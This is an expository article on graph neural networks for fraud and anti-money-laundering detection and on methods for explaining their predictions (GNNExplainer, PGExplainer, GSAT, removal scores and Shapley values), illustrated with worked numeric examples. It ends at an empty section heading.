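# Explaining graph neural network predictions with node and edge importance scores in regulated finance

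## Transaction graphs, graph neural networks and importance scores

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, which is a set of entities (nodes) and the links between them (edges). Banks and payment firms train GNNs to flag fraud, money laundering and bad credit risks, because much of the evidence lies in who deals with whom. The predictions come without reasons, so a second program, called an explainer, is meant to supply them afterwards by scoring how much each node, edge or input field mattered. Investigators often see a small network diagram of the top-scoring accounts and transfers. How informative the diagram is depends first on what went into the graph.

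### From payment records to a graph

Banks keep payments as rows in a table. Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, give a small example with eight payments among five accounts at three banks:

| Row | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | C | 1,400 USD |
| 1 | B | C | 710 EUR |
| 2 | E | C | 950 USD |
| 3 | C | D | 1,200 CHF |
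| 4 | E | D | 2,300 EUR |
| 5 | D | A | 1,100 USD |
| 6 | B | E | 650 USD |
| 7 | E | D | 2,500 USD |

In the graph, each account is a node and each payment is an arrow from payer to payee, labelled with the date, amount, currency and payment type. E paid D twice, so two arrows run from E to D. Rows 0, 3 and 5 form a loop in which money goes from A to C in May, from C to D in June and from D back to A in July. In the table, other payments separate these rows, and none of the three looks odd.

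Other firms link more than accounts. *xFraud* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a fraud detector for eBay whose graph has five kinds of node: transactions, buyers, payment tokens (such as a credit card), email addresses and shipping addresses. An edge joins each transaction to the things it involved, so two purchases made with the same stolen card are two edges apart. Only the transaction nodes start with data, so the model represents a card or an address using the purchases around it. The largest version of the graph had 1.1 billion nodes and 3.7 billion edges. *Graph neural networks for financial fraud detection* (Cheng, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reviews other ways to build graphs, including graphs of company ownership and of accounts with similar device use.

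How a graph is built determines what an explanation can refer to. An edge in the first graph is a payment that somebody can look up, while an edge in eBay's graph records that a purchase used a certain card. An explainer also cannot score edges that are missing from the data, and a bank sees only the transactions of its own account holders. D's bank, for example, would have rows 3 and 5 but not row 0, which ran between two customers of another bank, so it would have only two sides of the triangle.

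### Laundering as a shape

Much of the argument for using graphs in this field rests on laundering typologies, which are known patterns of money movement. Altman and colleagues build eight of them into their simulated data. In a fan-out, one account pays two or more others, and in a fan-in, two or more accounts pay one. Gather-scatter combines a fan-in and a fan-out at the same account, while scatter-gather sends money from one account through several intermediaries to a single collecting account. A cycle returns the money to the account where it started. The "random" pattern moves money through accounts under common control without returning it to the first account. A bipartite pattern moves money from one set of accounts to another, and a stack adds a further layer of accounts.

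A list of single transactions hides all of these. In a pattern from the laundering simulator *AMLNet* (2025), one account splits $19,752 into payments of $8,418, $6,435 and $4,899, each below the amount that triggers a report to the authorities. A classifier that processes one row at a time cannot connect the three payments, and each looks ordinary on its own.

*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) tested how much an account's neighbourhood helps a classifier detect laundering. The classifier was trained on data from Altman's team, first with the transaction fields alone and then with added features describing each account's neighbourhood. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100, combines the share of laundering caught with the share of alerts that were right. The first batch of neighbourhood features raised F1 from 0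 to 42 on the harder of two small datasets and from 48 to 77 on the easier one. The classifier was not a GNN, but with its full set of features it outscored the GNNs in the comparison on all six simulated datasets. There is strong evidence that links between accounts help, but weaker evidence that a bank needs a GNN to use them. The main advantage of a GNN is that nobody has to design the features by hand.

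The shape of a group of transactions doesn't prove guilt either. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AMLGENTEX* that fan-ins and fan-outs also occur in normal payments. For example, an employer creates a fan-out when it pays its staff.

### One round of message passing

A GNN reads the graph through message passing. In each round every node collects data from its direct neighbours, reduces them to one summary and mixes the summary with what it already held. Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*, write the general rule with interchangeable parts. A simple version is:

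new h(v) = max(0, a × h(v) + b × [mean of h(u) over the neighbours u of v] + c)

Here h(v) is the list of numbers that currently represents node v in the model (16 numbers in the baseline models of Tanis and colleagues). The model learns a and b, which are tables of weights, during training.

Suppose each account's list has a single entry, the share of incoming money that the account sends on within a day. Account M has 0.2, and its three neighbours P, Q and R have 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose also that training has produced a = 0.5, b = 1 and c = −0.3. The neighbours' mean is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.6, and M's new value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the bank's system raises an alert for values above 0.35, M's case goes to a human investigator, mostly because of its neighbours' values.

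Designers may replace the mean with a sum, which would give M 1.6, or with a maximum, which would give 0.7. The choice affects what the model can detect. Thirty neighbours in the same proportions would leave the mean at 0.6 but multiply the sum by ten, and the number of payers is what matters in a fan-in. None of these operations depends on the order of the neighbours, and every node uses the same rule. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) explains that one trained model can therefore run on graphs of any size.

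### How far the model can see

In a second round, M collects again from P, Q and R, whose values now reflect their own neighbours. After two rounds, M's value therefore depends on nodes up to two steps away, and after k rounds, on nodes up to k steps away. The part of the graph that can influence a prediction is called its receptive field.

Suppose messages run both ways along each payment between the five accounts in the table, and the model applies the rule above for two rounds. A prediction about B then draws on C and E, whom B paid, and through them on A and D, so all five accounts can affect it. The payment from D to A closes the loop, but it doesn't enter the calculation because it doesn't touch B, C or E. Any correct explanation of the model's output for B must therefore give that edge a score of zero, however suspicious it looks to an investigator.

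More rounds would let each node draw on a wider neighbourhood, but engineers seldom add many because repeated averaging makes nodes hard to tell apart. When Tanis and colleagues varied the depth, accuracy peaked at around four to six rounds on graphs where neighbours tend to share a label, but fell steadily with depth on graphs where they do not. Laundering partly resembles the second case, since launderers deliberately imitate ordinary customers. The size of the graph also limits how much of it a GNN can use. Altman and colleagues had their GNNs sample 100 neighbours at one step and 100 at two, so the prediction for a transfer between busy accounts uses only a sample of the surrounding graph.

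### Rare crimes, costly alerts

Laundering is rare even in data made for studying it. In the simulated sets of Altman and colleagues, it accounts for 1 transaction in 807 at the higher rate and 1 in 1,750 at the lower. At the lower rate, 1.75 million transactions would include 1,000 cases of laundering. A very good detector that catches 90% of laundering and wrongly flags only 1% of legitimate payments would find 900 of them, but it would also flag 17,490 legitimate payments, so about 95% of its alerts would be false.

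Tariq and Hassani quote the same 95% as an industry average. Their source is a vendor's web page, which is weak evidence alone, but the arithmetic makes the figure believable. A person has to review every alert, so an explanation that shortens the review saves money. The labels that real models learn from are also unreliable. Östman and colleagues note that banks' suspicious activity reports often record unverified suspicions rather than confirmed crimes.

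### What the scores measure

An explainer takes a trained model and one of its predictions and returns numerical scores for how much parts of the input mattered to that prediction. Edge scores apply to links between entities, node scores to the entities themselves, and feature scores to pieces of input data, such as the age of an account. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a team that includes researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, tests edge scores and feature scores separately.

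The simplest edge score is the drop in the model's output when the edge is removed. Without P, M's remaining neighbours average 0.45 and M's value falls from 0.40 to 0.25, so the edge to P scores 0.15. The edge to Q scores 0.10. Without R, M's value rises to 0.65, so the edge to R scores −0.25. This edge has the largest effect, and it lowers M's alert value. Other explainers learn the scores as a mask (a set of weights between 0 and 1 that scale each edge's influence), divide credit using Shapley values from game theory, or use the model's gradients or attention weights. These methods can give different scores for the same edge.

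Turning a list of edge scores into a diagram requires choosing which edges to show. According to *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025), the two usual methods are to keep every edge that scores above a threshold or to keep the k highest-scoring edges. The edges kept form the highlighted subgraph. With k = 2, M's diagram shows P and Q, two accounts that pass money on quickly, but omits R, which has the largest single influence on the result.

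### Explaining the model or explaining the crime

A diagram of this kind describes a model's calculation, which may have little to do with how the crime worked. Nerini and colleagues observe that a model can pick up patterns other than the ones people had in mind when they labelled the data, and they argue that an explanation must reflect what the model does. For example, users of the simulator by Östman and colleagues can give laundering payments a different average amount from normal ones. A model trained on such data might learn the amounts and ignore the loops.

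An explanation of that model that highlights the amounts is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the prediction depended on. An explanation that highlights a neat loop is plausible, meaning that a human expert finds it convincing. It may be right about the crime, but it is wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language software, illustrates the danger with a judge who reads a forecast of reoffending alongside an explanation and assumes the explanation shows how the model made the forecast. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because it has legal consequences. A fraud investigator who sees a loop on the screen is in much the same position as the judge.

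Researchers can test plausibility by asking experts. Faithfulness is harder to test, because nobody can directly observe what a large model based its decision on. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still treats faithfulness as an open problem because the available tests are proxies that make different assumptions and can give different results.

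Work on graphs often uses two such proxies, which *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) defines. A highlighted subgraph is sufficient if it yields the same prediction on its own, and necessary if removing it changes the prediction. The subgraph with P and Q meets both conditions, because M's value is 0.65 with only those two neighbours, which is enough to trigger the alert, and drops to 0 without them, which is not.

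A node or edge can be sufficient for an alert without being necessary, and vice versa. If the model used the maximum instead of the mean, P alone would give M 0.7, which is sufficient for an alert. But P would not be necessary, because M would still get 0.6 from Q, which is also enough. A model that flagged only complete loops would show the opposite case. The payment from D to A in the table's loop would be necessary, because the loop breaks without it, but not sufficient, because one payment does not form a loop.

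Azzolin and colleagues combine the pair into a single measure. They disturb everything outside the highlighted part and count how often the predicted label changes, then disturb the highlighted part and count again. The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is zero if either score is zero. This standard is demanding and sometimes odd. In the maximum example, P alone would get zero, even though P's value was the one the model used.

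### Three audiences

Rao and colleagues expect auditors, regulators and decision makers to read their explanations. In finance the readers fall into three groups with different needs.

An investigator deciding whether to pursue an alert needs a short list of accounts and transfers to check, and needs it quickly. Nerini and colleagues reflect the need for a short list in one of their measures, which counts how many changes to the graph, made in order of score, it takes to flip a prediction. They stop counting at 100 because, they argue, larger numbers make no difference to a human reader. A plausible explanation has some value for an investigator even if the model never relied on it, because the lead can still turn out to be true, and the payment records will show whether it is.

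Model validators (the staff who test a bank's models) and the public supervisors who oversee the bank want to know whether the model works for acceptable reasons. For them, a plausible but unfaithful diagram is worse than none. If the diagram highlighted a loop of transactions when the model actually relied on transaction amounts, it would hide the defect they are looking for. They also need the explainer to give the same scores each time they run it.

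The bank may have blocked the affected customer's payment or refused their loan application. A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant a statement of reasons, the adverse action notice. The customer needs to be told in words which of their own circumstances counted against them, so that they can correct a mistake or change something. Edge scores are poorly suited to this. M's own behaviour contributed 0.1 to the calculation and the neighbours contributed 0.6, so a faithful explanation would mostly describe what P and Q do with their money. M can hardly correct that, and the bank may have no right to disclose it.

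## Edge and node scores learned as a mask

Removing one edge at a time, as in the example of account M, can miss edges that have the same effect on the prediction. If either of two payments is enough to trigger an alert, deleting one still leaves the alert in place, so both score zero. An explainer that learns a mask adjusts the weights of all the edges in the receptive field together. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which explains a single prediction of a trained GNN without changing the GNN.

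### What GNNExplainer looks for

GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that carries as much information as possible about the prediction. Its starting formula is:

MI(Y, S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

Y is the label, here "alert" or "no alert". S is a candidate subgraph of the receptive field, with its node data. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is 0.69 when two labels are equally likely and 0.20 when one has a probability of 95%. The last term is the uncertainty that remains when the model receives only S, and MI, the mutual information, is H(Y) minus that term. H(Y) doesn't depend on the choice of subgraph, so the subgraph with the smallest last term has the highest MI.

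Entropy measures how sure the model is, whichever label it favours. If we treat M's value of 0.40 as a probability of laundering, with an alert above 0.35 as before, the entropy is 0.67. A subgraph that lowered the probability to 0.10 would cut the entropy to 0.33, so it would count as a better explanation of the alert despite no longer triggering one. Ying and colleagues avoid this in the version they run by minimising −log P(y | S) instead, where y is the label to explain and P is the model's probability for it. This quantity falls only when y becomes more likely.

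The user chooses y. In *torch_geometric.explain*, the explanation module of the open-source GNN library PyTorch Geometric, the "model" setting uses the model's own prediction as y, and the "phenomenon" setting uses the true label. If the model missed a case of laundering, "phenomenon" finds the payments that would best support an alert. That may help an investigator, but a validator who wants to know why the model raised no alert needs the "model" setting.

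### Fading edges instead of deleting them

A receptive field with only 30 edges has more than a billion subgraphs, too many to try. GNNExplainer therefore treats each edge as an independent coin flip with its own probability of staying in the graph. It then runs the model once on a graph in which every edge is faded to that probability. For each edge e it stores an unrestricted number r(e) and converts it to a weight:

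m(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(e)))

The weight m(e) is the edge score. Ying and colleagues justify the single run with Jensen's inequality, which relates the loss on the faded graph to the average loss over random subgraphs. If the loss were convex (bowl-shaped) in the edge weights, the loss on the faded graph would be a lower limit on that average, not the upper limit they describe, so a low value would not guarantee a low average. They acknowledge that neural networks break the convexity condition, and they rely on experiments in which the method found good explanations. The method is therefore motivated by mutual information, but its scores are not guaranteed to maximize it.

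Fading also creates inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as 40% of a payment. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, call this the "introduced evidence" problem, in which any weight other than 0 or 1 may add new meaning or noise to the graph.

Even setting an edge's weight to 0 can have a different effect from deleting the edge. Suppose the software multiplies each neighbour's value by its edge weight but still divides M's total by three. With R faded to 0, M averages 0.9, 0.8 and 0, and its value falls from 0.40 to 0.37. Deleting R's edge raised the value to 0.65, because M then averaged only P and Q. So the same edge supports the alert a little under fading and opposes it strongly under deletion. A mask couldn't show that opposition anyway, because its weights never go below 0.

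### Scoring the input data

GNNExplainer learns a second mask, F, with one weight for each input field, such as account age. Multiplying the data by F would fail to show the importance of fields whose value is already zero. If an alert depends on an account being 0 days old, multiplying its age by any weight still gives 0, so the field would look irrelevant.

Ying and colleagues therefore replace each value x with z + (x − z) × F, where z is drawn at random from other nodes' data. When F is 0 and z is 900, the model receives an age of 900 days. If the alert then disappears, age mattered to the prediction.

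This step is missing from PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*, which only multiplies the data by the mask. A bank that uses this version should be wary of low scores for fields where zero is informative, such as the number of earlier payments to the same person.

### The price of an edge

Without further constraints, the mask could keep every edge that helps even slightly. GNNExplainer adds penalties to keep the explanation small and its weights close to 0 or 1. In PyTorch Geometric's version, the loss for the edge mask is:

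loss = −log P(y | m, F) + λ × [sum of m(e)] + μ × [mean of ent(m(e))]

The user sets λ, the penalty for keeping an edge, and μ, the penalty for intermediate mask values. The function ent(m) = −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m) is zero when m is 0 or 1 and largest when m is 0.5. Two similar terms apply to the feature mask.

M's alert shows how much λ matters. The table gives the weights that minimise the loss when μ is 0 and fading works as described above.

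| λ | P | Q | R | M's value | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | yes |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.27 | no |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | no |

The model and the prediction are the same in every row. At the lowest λ, the diagram shows all three neighbours. At the highest, it shows only P, in a faded graph that would not trigger the alert. The entropy penalty can change the result again. With λ = 1 and μ = 1, a weight of 1 for Q gives a lower total loss than a weight of 0.63, so the best mask keeps P and Q in full and the masked graph triggers the alert again.

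The default values of λ and μ differ between software libraries. PyTorch Geometric sets λ to 0.005, the value used in the original experiments, and μ to 1.0. DIG, another open-source library, sets both to 0.001. Two analysts who run GNNExplainer with default settings in different libraries may therefore be minimising quite different losses.

A fixed penalty per edge also affects accounts with few neighbours differently from those with many. If M had 3,000 neighbours in the same proportions, each edge would affect the mean a thousand times less, but the penalty for keeping it would still be 0.005. The outcome would match the last row of the table, with M's value at 0.06. The advice in PyTorch Geometric is to adjust λ according to the average number of edges per node. The average is a poor guide in payment data, though, because the number of edges can vary widely between accounts, such as a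 pensioner's and a supermarket's.

### A new calculation for every alert

GNNExplainer finds the weights by gradient descent. It starts from small random values of r(e), so every edge begins with a weight near 0.5. At each step it runs the GNN on the faded graph, calculates how a small change in each r(e) would affect the loss, and moves every r(e) in the direction that lowers the loss. Ying and colleagues took 100 to 300 steps per prediction, on receptive fields of fewer than 100 nodes. The random start is one reason two runs can give different results.

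The number and size of the steps limit how far the scores can spread. PyTorch Geometric defaults to 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and its optimiser moves each r(e) by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Over 100 steps, r(e) can move by about 1, which takes a weight from 0.5 to about 0.73 or 0.27. A score of 0.73 may be close to the highest that a default run can produce, so an analyst who set the cut-off at 0.8 would probably get an empty diagram.

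Repeating the search for every alert is slow. In the benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, GNNExplainer's run time for node predictions was 0.87, compared with 0.01 for methods that use only gradients.

### PGExplainer: one network for all alerts

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, avoid the repeated search by training one small network to predict the edge scores. Their method, PGExplainer, works from the GNN's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each node after the last round of message passing. To explain a prediction about node v, it scores the edge between nodes i and j as follows:

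ω(i, j) = MLP([z_i ; z_j ; z_v])

Here z_i, z_j and z_v are the embeddings of the three nodes, and the semicolons mean that they are joined into one list. MLP is a small neural network that outputs a single number, ω. The same S-shaped function as before converts ω to a score between 0 and 1. Because z_v is part of the input, an edge can have different scores in the explanations of different accounts. In the experiments, each embedding had 20 numbers and the network had one hidden layer of 64 units, so there are about 4,000 weights to learn, however many edges the graph has.

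During training, PGExplainer scores the edges around a set of example nodes and uses the scores to draw random edge weights. It then runs the GNN on the weighted graph and adjusts the small network so that the GNN's output stays close to the original prediction. Each random weight comes from this formula:

weight = σ((log ε − log(1 − ε) + ω) / τ)

In this formula, σ is the S-shaped function, ε is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature that the user sets. A low temperature pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. For ω = 2 and ε = 0.3, a temperature of 0.1 gives a weight of almost exactly 1, while a temperature of 2 gives 0.64. Luo and colleagues lowered τ from 5 during training but stopped at 2 because lower values made the network harder to train. Their GNN therefore still received many edges with intermediate weights, so the introduced-evidence problem remains.

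Once trained, PGExplainer needs a single pass over the edges to explain a new alert, and Luo and colleagues measured it at up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. Their comparison includes the training GNNExplainer repeats for every prediction but leaves out PGExplainer's one-time training. Leaving it out is reasonable if a bank has thousands of alerts, but misleading if it has only a dozen. A bank must also retrain the explainer whenever it retrains the GNN, because the embeddings change.

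It is also hard to know when to stop training. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) tracked PGExplainer's training on molecules whose relevant parts are known to chemists. PGExplainer highlighted the right parts within 5 to 10 passes through the data, while its loss was still high. Further training lowered the loss but made the explanations much worse. A bank doesn't know the right explanations for its real alerts, so it could easily mistake the lower loss for progress.

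PGExplainer's main drawback is that it scores only edges. Luo and colleagues left out input fields because methods for other neural networks already cover them. But M's own behaviour contributed 0.1 to its alert, and PGExplainer cannot report that. If a GNN relied on the age of the accounts and ignored the links between them, PGExplainer would still rank the edges, and the resulting diagram would look normal.

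In the example of five accounts, E paid D twice, once 2,300 euros and once 2,500 dollars. PGExplainer always gives both payments the same score, because its formula contains the embeddings of E and D but nothing about the individual payment. GNNExplainer can give them different scores because it stores a number for each edge.

### Networks that score their own edges

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer explain a model that has already been trained, whereas a self-explaining network scores edges as part of making its prediction. Azzolin and colleagues write the general design as g(G) = f(q(G)), where G is the input graph, q is an extractor that scores its edges and f is a classifier that predicts from the scored graph. Training adjusts q and f together. Each prediction comes with its edge scores, without a separate explainer.

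GSAT, the network that Miao and colleagues propose, is a typical example. A GNN first produces an embedding for every node, and a small network turns the embeddings of each edge's two ends into a probability p. During training, GSAT keeps each edge with probability p and drops it otherwise, and the classifier must predict from what is left. The loss adds a charge for each edge to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

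β × [p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − r))]

The designer sets β, the strength of the penalty, and r, a default probability. The penalty is zero when p, the probability of keeping an edge, equals r, and it grows as p moves away from r. Training therefore raises p above r only if keeping the edge more often helps the prediction. An edge that carries no useful information settles at r instead of 0. If r is 0.5, a GSAT score of 0.5 means the edge is irrelevant, and a diagram of all edges scoring above 0.4 would show most of the graph.

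Miao and colleagues justify this design by arguing that an ordinary GNN learns from whole graphs and may predict poorly on fragments, which would make it unreliable for an explainer that tests fragments on it. Joint training also trains the classifier on incomplete graphs. GSAT's predictions were up to 5% more accurate than those of competing methods across eight datasets, which is evidence against the common worry that built-in explanations reduce accuracy.

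A strong penalty on edges can still reduce accuracy. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, varied this penalty in a self-explaining network on artificial graphs. Accuracy was around 95–97% at low penalties, about 93% at a penalty of 0.5 and 81% at a penalty of 1. A badly chosen penalty in such a network harms the predictions as well as the explanation, whereas in GNNExplainer it harms only the explanation. A bank that raises the penalty to get simpler explanations may therefore miss more money laundering.

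Built-in scores can also be unfaithful. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) prove in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that several networks with such scores, including GSAT, can reach the lowest possible loss while highlighting nodes unrelated to how they compute their predictions.

A bank that adopts this design also has to replace or retrain its detector, whereas GNNExplainer can run on the existing one. GSAT can start from an existing GNN, but training changes that GNN, so the scores explain the new model and don't explain past alerts from the old one. The GSAT experiments also test classification of whole graphs, such as molecules, while a bank usually wants to classify one account or payment inside a very large graph. Success on molecules is only indirect evidence that GSAT would work for a bank's task.

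### From edge scores to a diagram

All these methods return edge scores, but an investigator often wants to know which accounts matter. Edge scores can be combined into account scores in several ways, such as taking their sum, maximum or average. Suppose a utility company has ten edges that score 0.1 each, and a small trading firm has one edge that scores 0.8. The sum ranks the utility first, at 1.0 against 0.8, while the maximum and the average both rank the trading firm first, at 0.8 against 0.1. Sums favour busy accounts, which in payment data are often harmless. A diagram that shows every account touched by a surviving edge implicitly uses the maximum.

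PyTorch Geometric can also score nodes directly, using a mask that scales down all of a node's input data. This score reflects how much the prediction depends on the node's own data. An account that only relays money may have unremarkable data and get a low node score, even though the alert depends on the transfers that pass through it.

The last step is to apply a cut-off to the scores. Ying and colleagues look for the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least a chosen size. They set the size to 10 on real data. On artificial graphs they set it to the size of the correct answer, which no bank will know. PyTorch Geometric offers a fixed threshold or a fixed number of edges. If five edges score 0.71, 0.70, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.31, a threshold of 0.6 shows two of them and a threshold of 0.5 shows four. Asking for the top three includes the edge at 0.52 and leaves out the one at 0.51,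 though a second run could easily reverse their order. A validator who receives a diagram of the selected edges therefore also needs the cut-off and the penalty weights.

For predictions about a single node, Ying and colleagues then keep only the connected piece that contains that node. The result is tidy, but it can omit part of a laundering chain. If the transfer next to the flagged account scores just below the threshold, every transfer beyond it also disappears, however high its score, unless another path connects it to the account.

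## Edge and node scores from removal, Shapley values, gradients and attention

A learned mask is only one way to score edges. A small example shows how far the results of other methods can differ from it and from each other. Account T receives money from an ordinary merchant and from two flagged accounts, which the bank already suspects. The edges from the flagged accounts have weights a and b, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. The model's score for T is:

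score = 0.1 + 0.8 × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)]

The merchant's edge has no effect on the score. The score is 0.9 with one or both of the flagged senders' edges present and 0.1 with neither. If the bank raises an alert above 0.5, either flagged sender's edge is enough to trigger it.

### Removing one edge or node

The removal score, already used for account M, has this formula for an edge e:

removal(e) = f(G) − f(G without e)

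Here f is the model's output and G is the receptive field. Node removal works the same way, except that it removes all the node's edges at once. The explainer runs the model once on the full graph and once for each edge or node removed, so scoring 500 edges takes 501 runs.

All three of T's edges score 0, so an investigator who takes 0 to mean "irrelevant" would treat the flagged senders as no more important than the merchant. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe the same problem, which they call saturation, in a small network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to more than 1. Removing T's flagged edges together would reveal their effect of 0.8, but testing every pair among 500 edges takes 124,750 runs.

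### Removal scores called "causal"

Nguyen, Boersma and Acar (2025), in *Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks*, use removal scores to explain SAGE-FIN, a GNN that flags Bitcoin wallets and transactions. They call the results Granger-causal explanations. The score of an edge is:

C(e) = loss without e − loss with e

The loss is low when the model gives the right label a high probability, so an edge scores above zero if removing it worsens the prediction. With the common loss −log p, an edge whose removal cut that probability from 0.84 to 0.80 would score 0.05. The algorithm scores every edge within four steps of the wallet or transaction, discards those that score zero or less, and keeps the ten highest that form a connected subgraph. In T's case it would discard all three edges and draw nothing.

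Discarding negative scores also hides evidence against the prediction. For one flagged wallet, the model's probability of fraud was 0.84 on the full graph, 0.891 with only the top ten edges and 0.96 with only the top six. The probability rose because the omitted edges, taken together, had been lowering it, and the investigator sees none of them. Nguyen and colleagues take the closeness of 0.84 and 0.891 as proof that the ten edges drove the decision, but they checked only one wallet and one transaction, and did not compare the result with ten edges chosen at random.

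In time series analysis, a series X Granger-causes a series Y if past values of X improve forecasts of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. SAGE-FIN ignores the timing of transactions, so it borrows only the general idea of Granger causality, that a useful item improves the prediction. Deleting an edge is an experiment on the model, so a high score supports a causal claim about the model's calculation but not about the crime. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that Granger causality still rests on correlation and that hidden confounders can make its results misleading. For instance, if one criminal controls two wallets, the common owner may account for both the payment between them and the fraud, without the payment causing the fraud.

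As with GNNExplainer, the scores depend on which label they are measured against. If an honest wallet is wrongly flagged and its edges are scored against the true label, the top-scoring edges are those that supported classifying it as honest. About two-thirds of the wallets in the Bitcoin data have no true label.

SAGE-FIN reached an F1 score of 81 for both wallets and transactions, while XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 89 for wallets and 92 for transactions. Nguyen and colleagues present the explanations as their model's main advantage, but a handful of example diagrams is weak evidence for that claim.

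Diaconu and Pele (2026), in *Explainable AI in Financial Fraud Detection*, found a similar trade-off in the IEEE-CIS fraud dataset. XGBoost and CatBoost, both tree-based models, separated fraud from normal payments better than GraphSAGE, a GNN, but they judged the GNN better for interpreting fraud patterns and recommend combining the two kinds of model. They used Shapley values to explain the effect of input fields, and they removed edges and nodes, which they call ablation, to explain the effect of the graph. A bank that combines the models must keep track of which one raised each alert, because a network diagram based on ablation of the GNN does not explain an alert raised by the tree model.

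### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid T's zeros by testing each item in many different contexts. The method treats nodes, edges or input fields as players in a game whose payout is the model's output:

φ(j) = sum over S of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

There are n players, S is any group that excludes player j, and v(S) is the model's output when only the players in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before j. So φ(j) is the average change in output when j joins, if players join in random order.

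In T's case, a flagged sender adds 0.8 if it joins before the other flagged sender and nothing if it joins after. Each happens in half of the orders, so both senders get 0.4, and the merchant gets 0. *GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) lists four rules that only the Shapley value satisfies, and three of them are enough to determine these scores without averaging. Those three are that a player that never changes the output gets zero, interchangeable players get equal values, and the values add up to the difference in output between the full and the empty graph, here 0.8.

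Deleting one flagged edge changes nothing, so the 0.4 doesn't predict the effect of any single deletion. It also doesn't show how the two senders' effects combine, since each would still get 0.4 if both were needed to raise the score, as in 0.1 + 0.8ab. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, address this by also scoring groups of nodes. The interaction of a pair is their joint effect minus their separate effects. It is 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.8 when either sender is enough, and 0.8 − 0 − 0 = 0.8 when both are needed. A negative value means the two are redundant, and a positive one means they reinforce each other.

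The number of groups doubles with each added player. In an example from Muschalik and colleagues, computing the values directly for a molecule with 30 atoms takes about a billion model runs. Their method gets the exact values with 7,693 runs, because atoms that never fall in the same receptive field cannot interact. The method applies only to predictions about a whole graph, and only if the model combines its node results linearly. It helps a bank less, because a prediction about one account draws on all the nodes in a single receptive field, and a field of 30 nodes again requires about a billion runs.

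GraphSVX, by Duval and Malliaros, approximates Shapley values for a single account. Its players are the neighbouring nodes and the account's own input fields. It leaves out fields with values close to the average and nodes beyond the model's receptive field, then tests fields and nodes separately. With 10 fields and 15 nodes, testing them separately cuts the number of groups from 33.5 million to 33,792. GraphSVX samples from these, starting with groups that contain very few or nearly all of the players, then fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs and uses the coefficients as scores. Duval and Malliaros found it slower than PGExplainer but often about as fast as GNNExplainer.

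Testing fields and nodes separately can assign credit wrongly. GraphSVX varies the fields with no neighbours present, then varies the neighbours with all fields present. If an alert requires both a new account and a flagged sender, changing the account's age has no effect while the sender is absent, so age scores 0 and the sender gets all the credit. Ordinary Shapley values would split it equally. Duval and Malliaros report that the shortcut gave identical explanations in their experiments, but fraud rules often combine an account's own data with its contacts in this way. Their proof that the scores are Shapley values also assumes a linear model and independent fields, and T's model is not linear.

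An investigator may care more about a group of accounts than about each one. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which treats a whole connected subgraph as one player. SubgraphX starts from the full receptive field, prunes one node at a time and uses a tree search to concentrate on promising branches. It estimates the Shapley value of each candidate subgraph from 100 random groups of the other nodes. For T, the subgraph with one flagged sender would score 0.4 and the subgraph with both would score 0.8, so SubgraphX would show both senders if the size limit allowed.

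SubgraphX's search is slow. On molecules with an average of 25 atoms, it took 77.8 seconds per explanation, compared with 16.2 for GNNExplainer and 0.02 for PGExplainer after training. Calculating the Shapley values by full enumeration took more than ten hours. At 77.8 seconds each, explaining 1,000 alerts would take almost 22 hours on one machine, and payment neighbourhoods can be far larger than these molecules.

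Shapley scores also depend on what "absent" means. GraphSVX cuts an absent node off from the graph, while SubgraphX leaves it in place with all its data set to zero. PGM-Explainer substitutes average data. The choice can change whether a node counts for or against an alert. For account M, R counted against the alert when its edge was deleted but slightly for it when its value was faded to zero. Replacing R's value with an average of 0.6 would raise M's value from 0.40 to 0.57, so R would again count against the alert.

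### GNNExplainer and Shapley values side by side

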